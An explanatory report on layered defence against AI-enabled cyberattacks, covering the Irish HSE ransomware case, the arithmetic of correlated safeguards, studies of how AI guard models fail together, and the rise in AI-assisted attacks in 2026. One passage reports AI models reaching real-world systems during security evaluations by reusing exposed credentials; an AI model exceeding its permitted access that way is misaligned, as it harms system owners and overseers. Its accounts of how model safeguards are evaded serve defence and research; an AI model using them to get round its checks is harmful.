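# Defence-in-depth infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks

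## What is defence in depth, and what infrastructure does it need?

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several different safeguards, called layers, so that one failure does not let an attack succeed. On a computer network, the layers can include a password check, a software update, an alarm for odd behaviour and a spare copy of the data in a locked cupboard. The *defense-in-depth* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standard American definition, covers people and operations as well as technology.

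An AI-enabled attack is one in which an AI model does a material part of the work, whether or not people direct each step. Models can now find software flaws and work out how to exploit them quickly and cheaply enough to strain the people who defend computer systems. Any organisation can add layers of defence in response, but many of those layers depend on a wider infrastructure of people elsewhere who report attacks, check newly found flaws, test products or repair free software.

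### Origin of the idea

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who broke the front line would still not get through. The builders of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, also planned "lines of defense", which included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. If the backup shutdown system failed, a final device they called the "last ditch" would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators.

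Soldiers who defend in depth give up ground on purpose to wear the attacker out. Reactor engineers could not give up ground, but they kept the assumption that any one line of defence may fail. In a 1957 report that the NRC (2016) treats as a founding text, the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The term "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety at Hanford in 1958, and the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965.

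By 2000, American defence agencies were applying the phrase "defence in depth" to computer networks. In a brochure that February, the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces, compared a well-protected network to a medieval castle with its ditch, rings of wall and inner keep. The Joint Staff also warned that repeating the same method on successive barriers may not stop varied attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should cover the weaknesses of another.

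The National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, a short strategy paper, starts from the premise that even the best security products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one. It therefore recommends putting several different kinds of obstacles between the adversary and the target, each able to detect an intruder as well as block one. Against a dishonest employee, for instance, the first layer is background checks and physical security, and the second is access controls with an audit trail. Detection raises the intruder's risk, and enough obstacles can make a break-in take more resources than it is worth.

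AI developers have since adopted the term for the protections on a model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it to mean layering several safeguards, because users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. They expect these safeguards to miss some incidents, so they also emphasise society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. For a hospital or a water company, all of an AI developer's safeguards together form only the outermost layer of defence.

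### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal group plans to attack a hospital with ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can sell back the key. *Protect your organisation against ransomware*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides such an incident into three phases: initial access, consolidation and preparation, and impact on the target. The group has to find a way in before the first phase can begin.

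The hospital is invented, but many of its failures also happened in Ireland in 2021, when criminals used Conti ransomware to cripple the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, gives an unusually full account of layers failing one after another. The attack predates today's AI models and used fairly well-known techniques, which shows how little skill it required even then.

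The group begins by asking an AI model to search the program that hospital staff use to log in from home. The model finds a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Limits on the model are the layer of defence that could stop the group here. The developer can train the model to refuse, close the group's account, or reserve its most capable models for users it has vetted. A disguised request may get past these limits. They don't apply to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's controls. According to CyberScoop, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) expect advanced hacking capability to become broadly available within the year, despite developers' efforts to withhold it.

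The group would have found no flaws if the login program's code had been secure. The company that wrote the program could have used tools that rule out whole classes of mistake, or hired a red team, testers who are allowed to attack a system to expose its weaknesses. A red team is independent when its members come from outside the organisation that develops or owns the system.

The group now needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, and the model helps to write one. If the group attacks before the developer has a fix available, the flaw is a zero-day, and the hospital must rely on its other layers. Often, though, someone well-intentioned has already found the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, that person reports it privately to the developer and publishes it after an agreed time, often 90 days, while the developer prepares a patch, a software change that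 removes the vulnerability. The disclosed flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

A patch protects the hospital only once someone there installs it, and hospitals have reasons for being slow. PwC found no effective patching across the Irish health network. Many machines still ran the outdated Windows 7, and the HSE had to upgrade its national medical imaging system before it could replace them. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a software flaw. In the Irish attack, they emailed a malicious spreadsheet, which an employee opened on 18 March 2021. The antivirus software on that workstation hadn't received an update to its list of known threats in more than a year.

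Once inside, the group controls one machine and wants the patient records, the administrators' accounts and the backups. The hospital can confine the group by dividing its network into sections, requiring a second proof of identity for access to each important system, and giving every account only the access its owner needs. Ireland's national health network had few internal divisions, which made it easy for staff to reach the applications they used but also made it easy for the intruders to get into seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May.

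While the group explores and copies data, it leaves traces, and detecting them becomes the hospital's best chance of stopping the attack. The attackers in the Irish case were inside for eight weeks. According to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, the HSE's antivirus software identified Cobalt Strike, a tool common in ransomware attacks, on six servers on 7 May, and nobody took appropriate action. The Department of Health's software also detected suspicious activity, but its staff acted in time, contacting the national cyber centre and keeping the ransomware off most of the department's systems.

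Finally the group runs its ransomware and demands payment, and the only defence left is recovery. In *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to assume that some malware will get in, and to keep backups disconnected from the network because attackers look for them. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time. The ransomware ran early on 14 May and encrypted 80% of the HSE's IT environment, according to the US health department (HHS). Staff went back to pen and paper, and the services that still kept paper records arguably coped best.

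The HSE refused to pay. Six days later the attackers released the decryption key anyway, and PwC judged that without it the health service would very probably have lost significant amounts of data. Even with the key, the HSE took until 14 June to decrypt about half of the servers and until 21 September to finish.

### Layers and shared infrastructure

The HSE could have bought most of what it lacked. It had about 15 people in cybersecurity roles for a service with more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found that they did not have the expertise for the tasks expected of them. More staff, a divided network and better backups are layers in the strict sense, because one organisation can pay for them and get most of the protection.

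Infrastructure serves many organisations, and no single organisation will build it because most of the benefit goes to others. A hospital that paid a programmer to repair a free software library would bear the whole cost of protecting every bank, school and airline that uses it. The hospital would also have little reason to start with that library rather than any of the hundreds of others in the products it buys.

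Connecting systems makes the problem worse. The Joint Staff described a "shared-risk environment", in which one vulnerable system exposes all the systems that trust it, and the National Security Agency warned that a risk accepted by one organisation is shared by many. PwC found this in Ireland, where each body on the health network made some of its own security decisions, all of them bore the consequences, and no common minimum standard applied to those that connected. A compromised supplier can also expose its customers. In November 2026 a suspected ransomware attack made the University Hospital of Guadeloupe postpone surgery and suspend radiotherapy. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, mentioned no role for AI but reported that investigators were examining whether the intruders came through an IT supplier that hackers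 had reportedly compromised months before.

Four kinds of infrastructure recur in proposals for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. One is shared reporting, in which victims and AI companies send incident reports to a body that can act on them. An incident report is a structured account of an attack, misuse or dangerous failure. In Ireland, the warnings were scattered. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, another passed alerts to the HSE's IT office on 12 May, and the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team on 13 May. A shared reporting body might have connected these warnings, but someone at the HSE would still have needed to be able to respond. Many incidents are never reported to such a body. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a count that the Health Management Academy had to compile from news reports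 and announcements, because hospitals do not report all such disruptions to the US federal government.

A clearinghouse does comparable work for flaws. It receives findings from many parties, triages them, removes duplicates and coordinates the fixes. Triage means establishing whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, and how soon it needs fixing. Independent red teams test other things that a hospital cannot test for itself, such as whether an AI company's misuse filter withstands a determined user. Somebody also has to write the patches. For open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, the project's maintainers do this, often unpaid, so funding for them is as much a part of the infrastructure as any reporting centre.

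| Layer | What an organisation can do itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the AI model | Nothing, unless it develops the model | Independent red teams that try to get past the limits |
| Secure code | Choose its suppliers with care | Maintainers with time and money to repair shared code |
| Patching | Install fixes quickly | People who disclose flaws, and a clearinghouse to sort them |
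| Network barriers | Divide its network and restrict accounts | Minimum standards for every body that connects |
| Detection | Watch its systems and act on alerts | Incident reports from earlier victims |
| Recovery | Keep offline backups and practise restoring them | Decryption tools and outside specialists |

Parts of this infrastructure already exist. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs an early-warning service and, for eligible organisations, a filter that blocks known malicious sites. The No More Ransom Project collects decryption tools from the main security vendors. These services are useful but fairly modest, and they were designed for attackers who worked at human speed.

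### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement of 22 June, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence within months. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI lets people find and exploit, at enormous scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, rather than creating new kinds of attack. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported Horne's example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Each patch protects a system only once it is installed, so every new one adds work for the system's users. At that point,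 officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, so the urgency rests more on what models can do and how slowly organisations patch than on the number of victims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives another reason to act early, which is that dealing with the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model is also practice for the next generation of threats.

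Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Defence against AI-enabled attacks concerns malicious use, mainly cyberattacks, where most of the institutions and evidence are. Biological and chemical threats, deepfakes and malfunctions matter here only where the same institution would deal with them. For example, in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The owners of those systems needed the same warning and repairs as any other victim, although these were not criminal campaigns.

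## How much protection do several layers give?

The case for adding a layer is that failure rates multiply when layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. If a hospital has three such layers and each lets through 10% of the attacks that reach it, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of all attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same reasoning and includes the remark that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

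That 0.1% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At 0.1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of success, and a thousand give about 63%. The attempts have to differ, though. Sending the same file to the same scanner a thousand times is effectively one attempt, because the scanner will normally return the same answer.

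All of this holds only if the layers really are independent, and safety researchers have argued about that for decades.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safety is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a weakness in it, and harm follows when the holes in all the slices line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices might then include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site on first meeting the patient, and a second check, in the operating room, of the records and the mark.

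Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted this way of thinking with the habit of blaming accidents on the forgetfulness or inattention of nurses and surgeons. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, found that his several earlier versions of the model were far less influential than the Swiss cheese version. They think its looseness helped it spread, since people in different jobs could interpret it in their own way. The looseness is also a drawback, because people who use the model may not agree on what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well. On average, they agreed with his interpretation on about 15 of 23 points, when guessing would have produced 11.5.

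The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, objected that the model assumes barriers are independent and that chance partly determines whether the holes line up. Sidney Dekker thought it encouraged people to perfect each part of a system and neglect the whole. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defended Reason against both. He accepted that real barriers are often not independent, but did not count that against the model. In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, rather than because of extraordinary bad luck. The Irish ransomware attack fits his description, since the antivirus software was out of date.

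Even the model's defenders do not claim that barriers are independent in practice. The model has a further weakness when applied to security, because attackers look for holes that line up, whereas in an accident the holes line up without anyone intending it.

### Failures with a common cause

A simple way to put shared weakness into the arithmetic is to suppose that, with probability c, something defeats every layer at once. Otherwise the layers fail independently, as before. The pass rate becomes:

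c + (1 − c) × (the product of the layers' separate pass rates)

With three layers at 10% and c at 2%, the pass rate is about 2.1%, some twenty times higher than 0.1%. A fourth layer of the same quality barely helps, because the pass rate can't fall below c. Halving c to 1% cuts the pass rate to about 1.1%.

A hospital has several likely sources of shared failure. If one supplier provides the login system, the antivirus software and the monitoring, a criminal who compromises that supplier may get past all three. A criminal with a stolen administrator password can open the network barriers, switch off the alarms and delete any backups that are still connected. Several misuse filters may use the same AI model, so a request that gets past one gets past the rest. A security team as small as the one at Ireland's HSE can also fall behind on patching, antivirus updates and alerts at the same time.

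Nuclear engineers have measured this kind of failure for longer than anyone in computer security. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines common-cause failure as several redundant components failing from a shared cause within the period that matters. Redundant components are spares that can each do the same job, such as a plant's emergency diesel generators. The idea dates to at least the 1975 American reactor safety study.

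The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) covers events at American reactors between 1980 and 1995. Its mundane examples include contaminated fuel, which can disable all of a plant's emergency generators, and one wrong number in a calibration procedure, which can misadjust several relief valves. In one case, staff drained the day tanks of all the emergency generators at once for a chemistry test. The Commission counted 131 common-cause events and 1,346 independent failures for emergency generators, though the 131 include events that only degraded some of the generators. Maintenance was a major contributor, and later modifications introduced many of the design problems. Procedural mistakes by staff caused few of the events overall, but a larger share of those in which every component failed completely.

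Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, compiled estimates of how often a failure in a pair of redundant parts disables both. The estimates ranged from about 1.7% to 4.7% of failure events, depending on the years covered and the version of the estimate. Even percentages this small can make joint failure much more likely than it would be if the parts failed independently. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. But between them the pumps produce about two failures in every 1,000 demands, and if 2.6% of those failures disable both, the pair fails together about 50 times in a million.

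After a failure, plant owners have often tried to show that it was isolated, either by testing the spare successfully or by pointing out that the spare contained different parts. The Commission does not accept either as proof, because a generator that starts today may still depend on the maintenance programme that ruined the other one. Similarly, a hospital's products from three different suppliers may all depend on the one overstretched team that configures them.

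### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Many of the safeguards that AI developers stack around their models are themselves AI models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then assessed seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that three relatively cheap techniques, which train a model on feedback from people or other models, share almost all their weaknesses because they depend on the same training process. They call this assessment exploratory, and it is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

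Most stacks lie between the extremes. For two layers with pass rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint pass rate when both layers judge the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the product of the two failure rates. If each layer lets through 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.3, the two together let through 3.7%, compared with 1% if they failed independently. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops almost two thirds of what the first one lets through. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, the safeguards did not fail independently, and each one's apparent strength depended on the attacker.

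The clearest measurement so far comes from a related problem, stopping an AI agent from doing something destructive, such as deleting a company's database. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were "judges", language models that read the action and return a verdict.

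The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If these failures were independent, both layers would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, which is close to the actual 1.3%. By the same calculation, two judges that each missed 10.5% would have had 1.1% in common, but they had 5.2%. In the shared-failure formula above, that overlap corresponds to a c of almost 5%.

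Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would have let through as many dangerous actions. When a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss, any two judges protect only as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, partly because some actions are hard for every judge. Yang could not establish how much this contributes. The rules plus one judge protect about as well as two independent layers. However, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases about cloud computing and similar matters, which they were not written to cover. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, so none of these figures is a worst case.

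Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed, because the judges were already catching the same cases. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that some of the three-judge stacks had missed. A security product's accuracy in isolation is therefore a poor guide to what it adds, and organisations buying one need to know what it catches that their existing layers miss.

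Buying the second judge from a different company made little difference in Yang's data. Other work suggests that this is because models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also among models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. These studies used forecasts and test questions rather than attacks, and the models in the two 2025 papers are now old. If the trend has continued, though, replacing both filters with better models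 will lower each one's miss rate but may also make the remaining misses coincide more often.

Layers that use different methods seem to help more than layers from different suppliers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) paired a filter that reads the conversation with a probe, a small detector that reads the internal activity of the protected model. The pair let through fewer attacks than two conversation filters did, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the filter's. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that, across 15 open-weight models, probes agreed on fewer false claims than the models' written answers did, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated. Because that experiment compared one model's probe with another's, the two results are compatible if the benefit comes from mixing methods and not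 from probes as such.

### Attackers who learn and defenders who notice

The calculations so far assume that an attacker must pass every layer in a single attempt and learns nothing from failing. Real intruders often keep the access they gain. Suppose an attacker can see when they have passed a layer and can start the next attempt from there. If each layer lets through 10% of attempts, passing one layer takes ten attempts on average, and passing three takes about 30 rather than 1,000.

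| Layers that each let through 10% | Average attempts, three layers | Average attempts, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the attacker must pass all at once | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The same, with a 2% chance of shared failure | 48 | 50 |
| The attacker beats them one at a time and keeps the gain | 30 | 40 |

Defenders can hide some of an attacker's progress. If a login page asks for a code only after accepting the password, the attacker learns that the password was right. Defenders can avoid this by asking for both together and showing the same error message whichever is wrong. Progress is much harder to hide inside a network, because an intruder who has taken over a machine can usually tell that they have succeeded.

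Detection limits the attacker in another way, by ending the attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the attacker expelled for good with probability d. Every attempt then ends in success, in expulsion or in another try. Only the first two finish the campaign, so the chance that it finishes in success is:

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With no detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working (s) and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being caught (d), the attacker eventually succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising d to 5% cuts that to about 2%. When s is much smaller than d, the attacker's chance of success is close to s divided by d, so catching five times as many failed attempts reduces it roughly as much as making each attempt five times less likely to work.

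Detection can't make up for layers that share a weakness. With a 2% chance of shared failure, the same 5% detection rate leaves the attacker a 30% chance of eventually succeeding. If the layers are independent but the attacker can beat them one at a time, the chance is about 33%. This is a good reason to build detection into every layer, as the National Security Agency advised.

Expulsion also has to last. An attacker who can return under 50 fresh accounts, each with a 2% chance of success, again has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Incident reports can help, because an organisation that knows which accounts, addresses and tools an intruder used elsewhere is more likely to recognise the intruder's next attempt.

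More sensitive detection produces more false alarms, which accumulate across layers because any one layer can raise them. Three independent layers that each wrongly stop 5% of legitimate activity will together stop about 14% of it. The combined rate can be higher than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack refused 83% of harmless test requests, although testing its components one at a time had implied 60%. Hospital staff will look for ways around that many obstacles and start to ignore that many alerts.

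AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, change these calculations mainly by making attempts cheaper. If an attempt takes $100 of a skilled person's time, a thousand attempts cost $100,000, which is more than most hospitals are worth to an attacker. If an agent can make the attempt for $1, the same campaign costs $1,000. Adding an independent layer that lets through 10% of attempts means the attacker needs ten times as many on average, but a hundredfold fall in the cost of each attempt more than offsets that. Agents can also work on many targets at once and record everything that has worked, so a weakness common to many hospitals becomes more valuable to find.

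The detection formula puts no limit on the number of attempts, so it already covers an attacker who never tires. Under this formula, repeated attempts only give the defender more chances to catch the attacker, provided that someone acts on the alarm in time. The HSE had a week between its first antivirus alerts and the encryption of its systems, but an AI agent that works through the night may leave the defender only a few hours.

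## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

AI favours attackers by making attacks cheaper to attempt, but defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software and watch their networks. Whether one side gains more depends on how AI changes the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this balance can shift as spending grows, even when neither side outspends the other. Scholars of war have mostly treated it as a fixed feature of a period's technology.

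### A finite stock of flaws

Their model of cyberattack concerns zero-days. A program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the two searches are unrelated, the defender has missed any given flaw with probability 1 − D/N, and the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

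A × (1 − D/N)

Neither A nor D can exceed N. In a program with ten flaws, two sides that search equally hard get these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few of a program's flaws, they tend to have found different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each finds more than half the flaws, more searching leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days, because the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better search tools have the same effect as a larger budget for both sides. If a program has ten flaws, an AI model that raises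 each side's findings from two to four therefore helps the attacker, while one that raises them from five to ten leaves the attacker with no zero-days.

If a single zero-day is enough to break in, the right-hand column matters more than the middle one, and its values barely change until the defender has found every vulnerability. Other layers of defence are valuable partly because they can mean that one zero-day is no longer enough.

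Garfinkel and Dafoe also measure the balance by how much effort an attacker needs for a given result. If the defender has found five flaws in the ten-flaw program, the attacker must find two to expect one zero-day, which takes two fifths of the defender's effort. If the defender has found nine, the attacker must find all ten, which takes slightly more effort than the defender spent.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each side's findings grow in proportion to its effort until it has found every flaw. Real searches may well overlap, which helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and if the overlap were complete, a defender who searched as hard as the attacker would leave the attacker no zero-days. Similarity between models, which weakens a stack of AI safeguards,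 could therefore help the defender here, although the studies of shared errors did not cover the search for flaws.

New flaws help attackers, because defenders will never find every flaw if programmers add them faster than defenders find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that, even with overlapping searches and diminishing returns, more searching helps attackers at first and defenders later. These two factors can still greatly change how much searching it takes before defenders benefit, especially if the last few flaws are the hardest to find.

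In the formula, a flaw also counts as removed once the defender finds it, so a hospital that is slow to install patches has a smaller D than the company that wrote the software.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly pointless. The model gives the same result when a program has many flaws. If there are 1,000, a defender who finds ten reduces the number an attacker finds by only 1%. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is therefore about how many flaws are left, which neither side can observe directly.

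The pattern also depends on defenders being able to cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, for example, because a ship's defensive missiles would start to interfere with one another. They left phishing, in which the attacker deceives a member of staff, for later work. It is unclear what complete coverage would mean for phishing, because there is no finite list of ways to deceive someone.

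### Searching for flaws and acting on them

A company can search its own program for vulnerabilities before release, when attackers have not yet seen it, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. Owners can also search software that is already in use. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which government teams used advanced AI models to scan their own public code. The organisers gave the teams access to models, let them build their own tools and developed whatever worked best each week. They wanted experience with real code because a model that scores well on benchmarks is not necessarily good at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

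Because that code is public, attackers can scan it too. The government has the advantage of being able to change the code, which helps most if its teams search it before attackers do.

Attackers need only one gap, and they do not have to keep anything running. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, drew on the second point in September 2026 when he argued that AI would help attackers more in the short term. As Martin reported, Chismon thinks attack suits automation because an exploit either works or does not, which gives an AI agent a clear signal of success. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a patch that disables remote access or a network rule that blocks a vital service can cause the kind of disruption an attacker would. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

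This argument is much stronger for changing systems than for searching them for flaws. A defender can test an exploit on a copy of a program and see as clearly as an attacker would whether it works, without any risk to patients or customers. AI may therefore help defenders find flaws about as much as it helps attackers, but help defenders much less with repairs. The NCSC is nevertheless building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

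The Five Eyes agencies described a similar difference in timing. In their joint June statement, published in the United States as the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they expected AI to improve defence "over time", but said it was already making attacks faster and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. They gave no figures. They advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. They said these measures had become more urgent, but did not present any of them as new.

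### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In early 2026 most of the evidence that attackers were using AI came from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues relied on the companies' own security analyses to report that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real operations. Evidence from a public agency followed on 24 November, when the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by Chismon and two colleagues, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

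Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving what the UK's cyber agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs originally designed for red teams in which AI agents operate hacking tools. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

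These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. But the frameworks work faster than people without them, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The frameworks are also cheap to run at scale, because attackers can combine them with capable open-weight models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

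Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about flaws that the defender has not found, so it does not directly cover this kind of attack. Each organisation has its own set of known weaknesses, such as unpatched machines, forgotten keys and old accounts. It can search for these from the inside, with better information than any outsider, and may be able to fix most of them, though small organisations are the least able to do so. The NCSC thinks that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. AI could therefore leave a well-run bank roughly as safe as before while making a neglected hospital much easier to attack.

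The agents are also noisy, which for now makes them fairly easy to detect. The NCSC warned that this may change if developers of future frameworks prioritise stealth. Even noisy attacks succeed when nobody acts on the alerts, as happened in Ireland in 2021.

The agency's longer forecast, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028 and draws partly on classified intelligence. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes four of its judgements:

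- Russia, China and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028.
- Many systems will almost certainly remain vulnerable to AI tools that find and exploit weaknesses.
- Attackers are likely to use AI against known flaws in the old technology that runs critical infrastructure, and to exploit openings that AI tools create there.
- Someone is highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

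These judgements are more specific than those in the NCSC's previous assessment, which covered the period to 2027 and said AI would make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The NCSC now also says that attackers can be less careful about losing access to a network, because they will be able to replace it easily. That makes expelling an intruder less useful.

Most of the forecast concerns what attackers will do. Defenders could keep up with more frequent and more sophisticated attacks if defences improved at the same rate. The prediction that many systems will stay vulnerable bears most directly on the balance between attackers and defenders, and it is at least as much about people neglecting their systems as about AI.

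### The sceptical case

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks people greatly overestimate AI attacks. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he pointed out that attackers automated their work long before generative AI. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours, and in 2003, SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes. A language model is slow by comparison, and criminals can already rent good tools for most of what they need.

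An important part of a ransomware attack is getting from the first compromised machine to the accounts that control the whole network, and people still do much of this work. Hutchins thinks a simple script could automate it on most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered to because they succeed often enough by hand. He cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, the average time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. It was 29 minutes in 2025, but had been falling since 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

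The trend shows that attackers could get faster without generative AI, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI after 2022, since several causes could produce the same steady fall. Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare also became outdated quickly, because the NCSC dates the marked rise it reports from the month he published.

His cost estimate needs similar care. He calculated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000 for each successful takeover of a simulated company network, even with nobody defending it, and that criminals could hire several people for that money. But the attackers the NCSC described were using cheaper models against easier weaknesses. Models have also improved, and by 1 December two had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step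 Change*.

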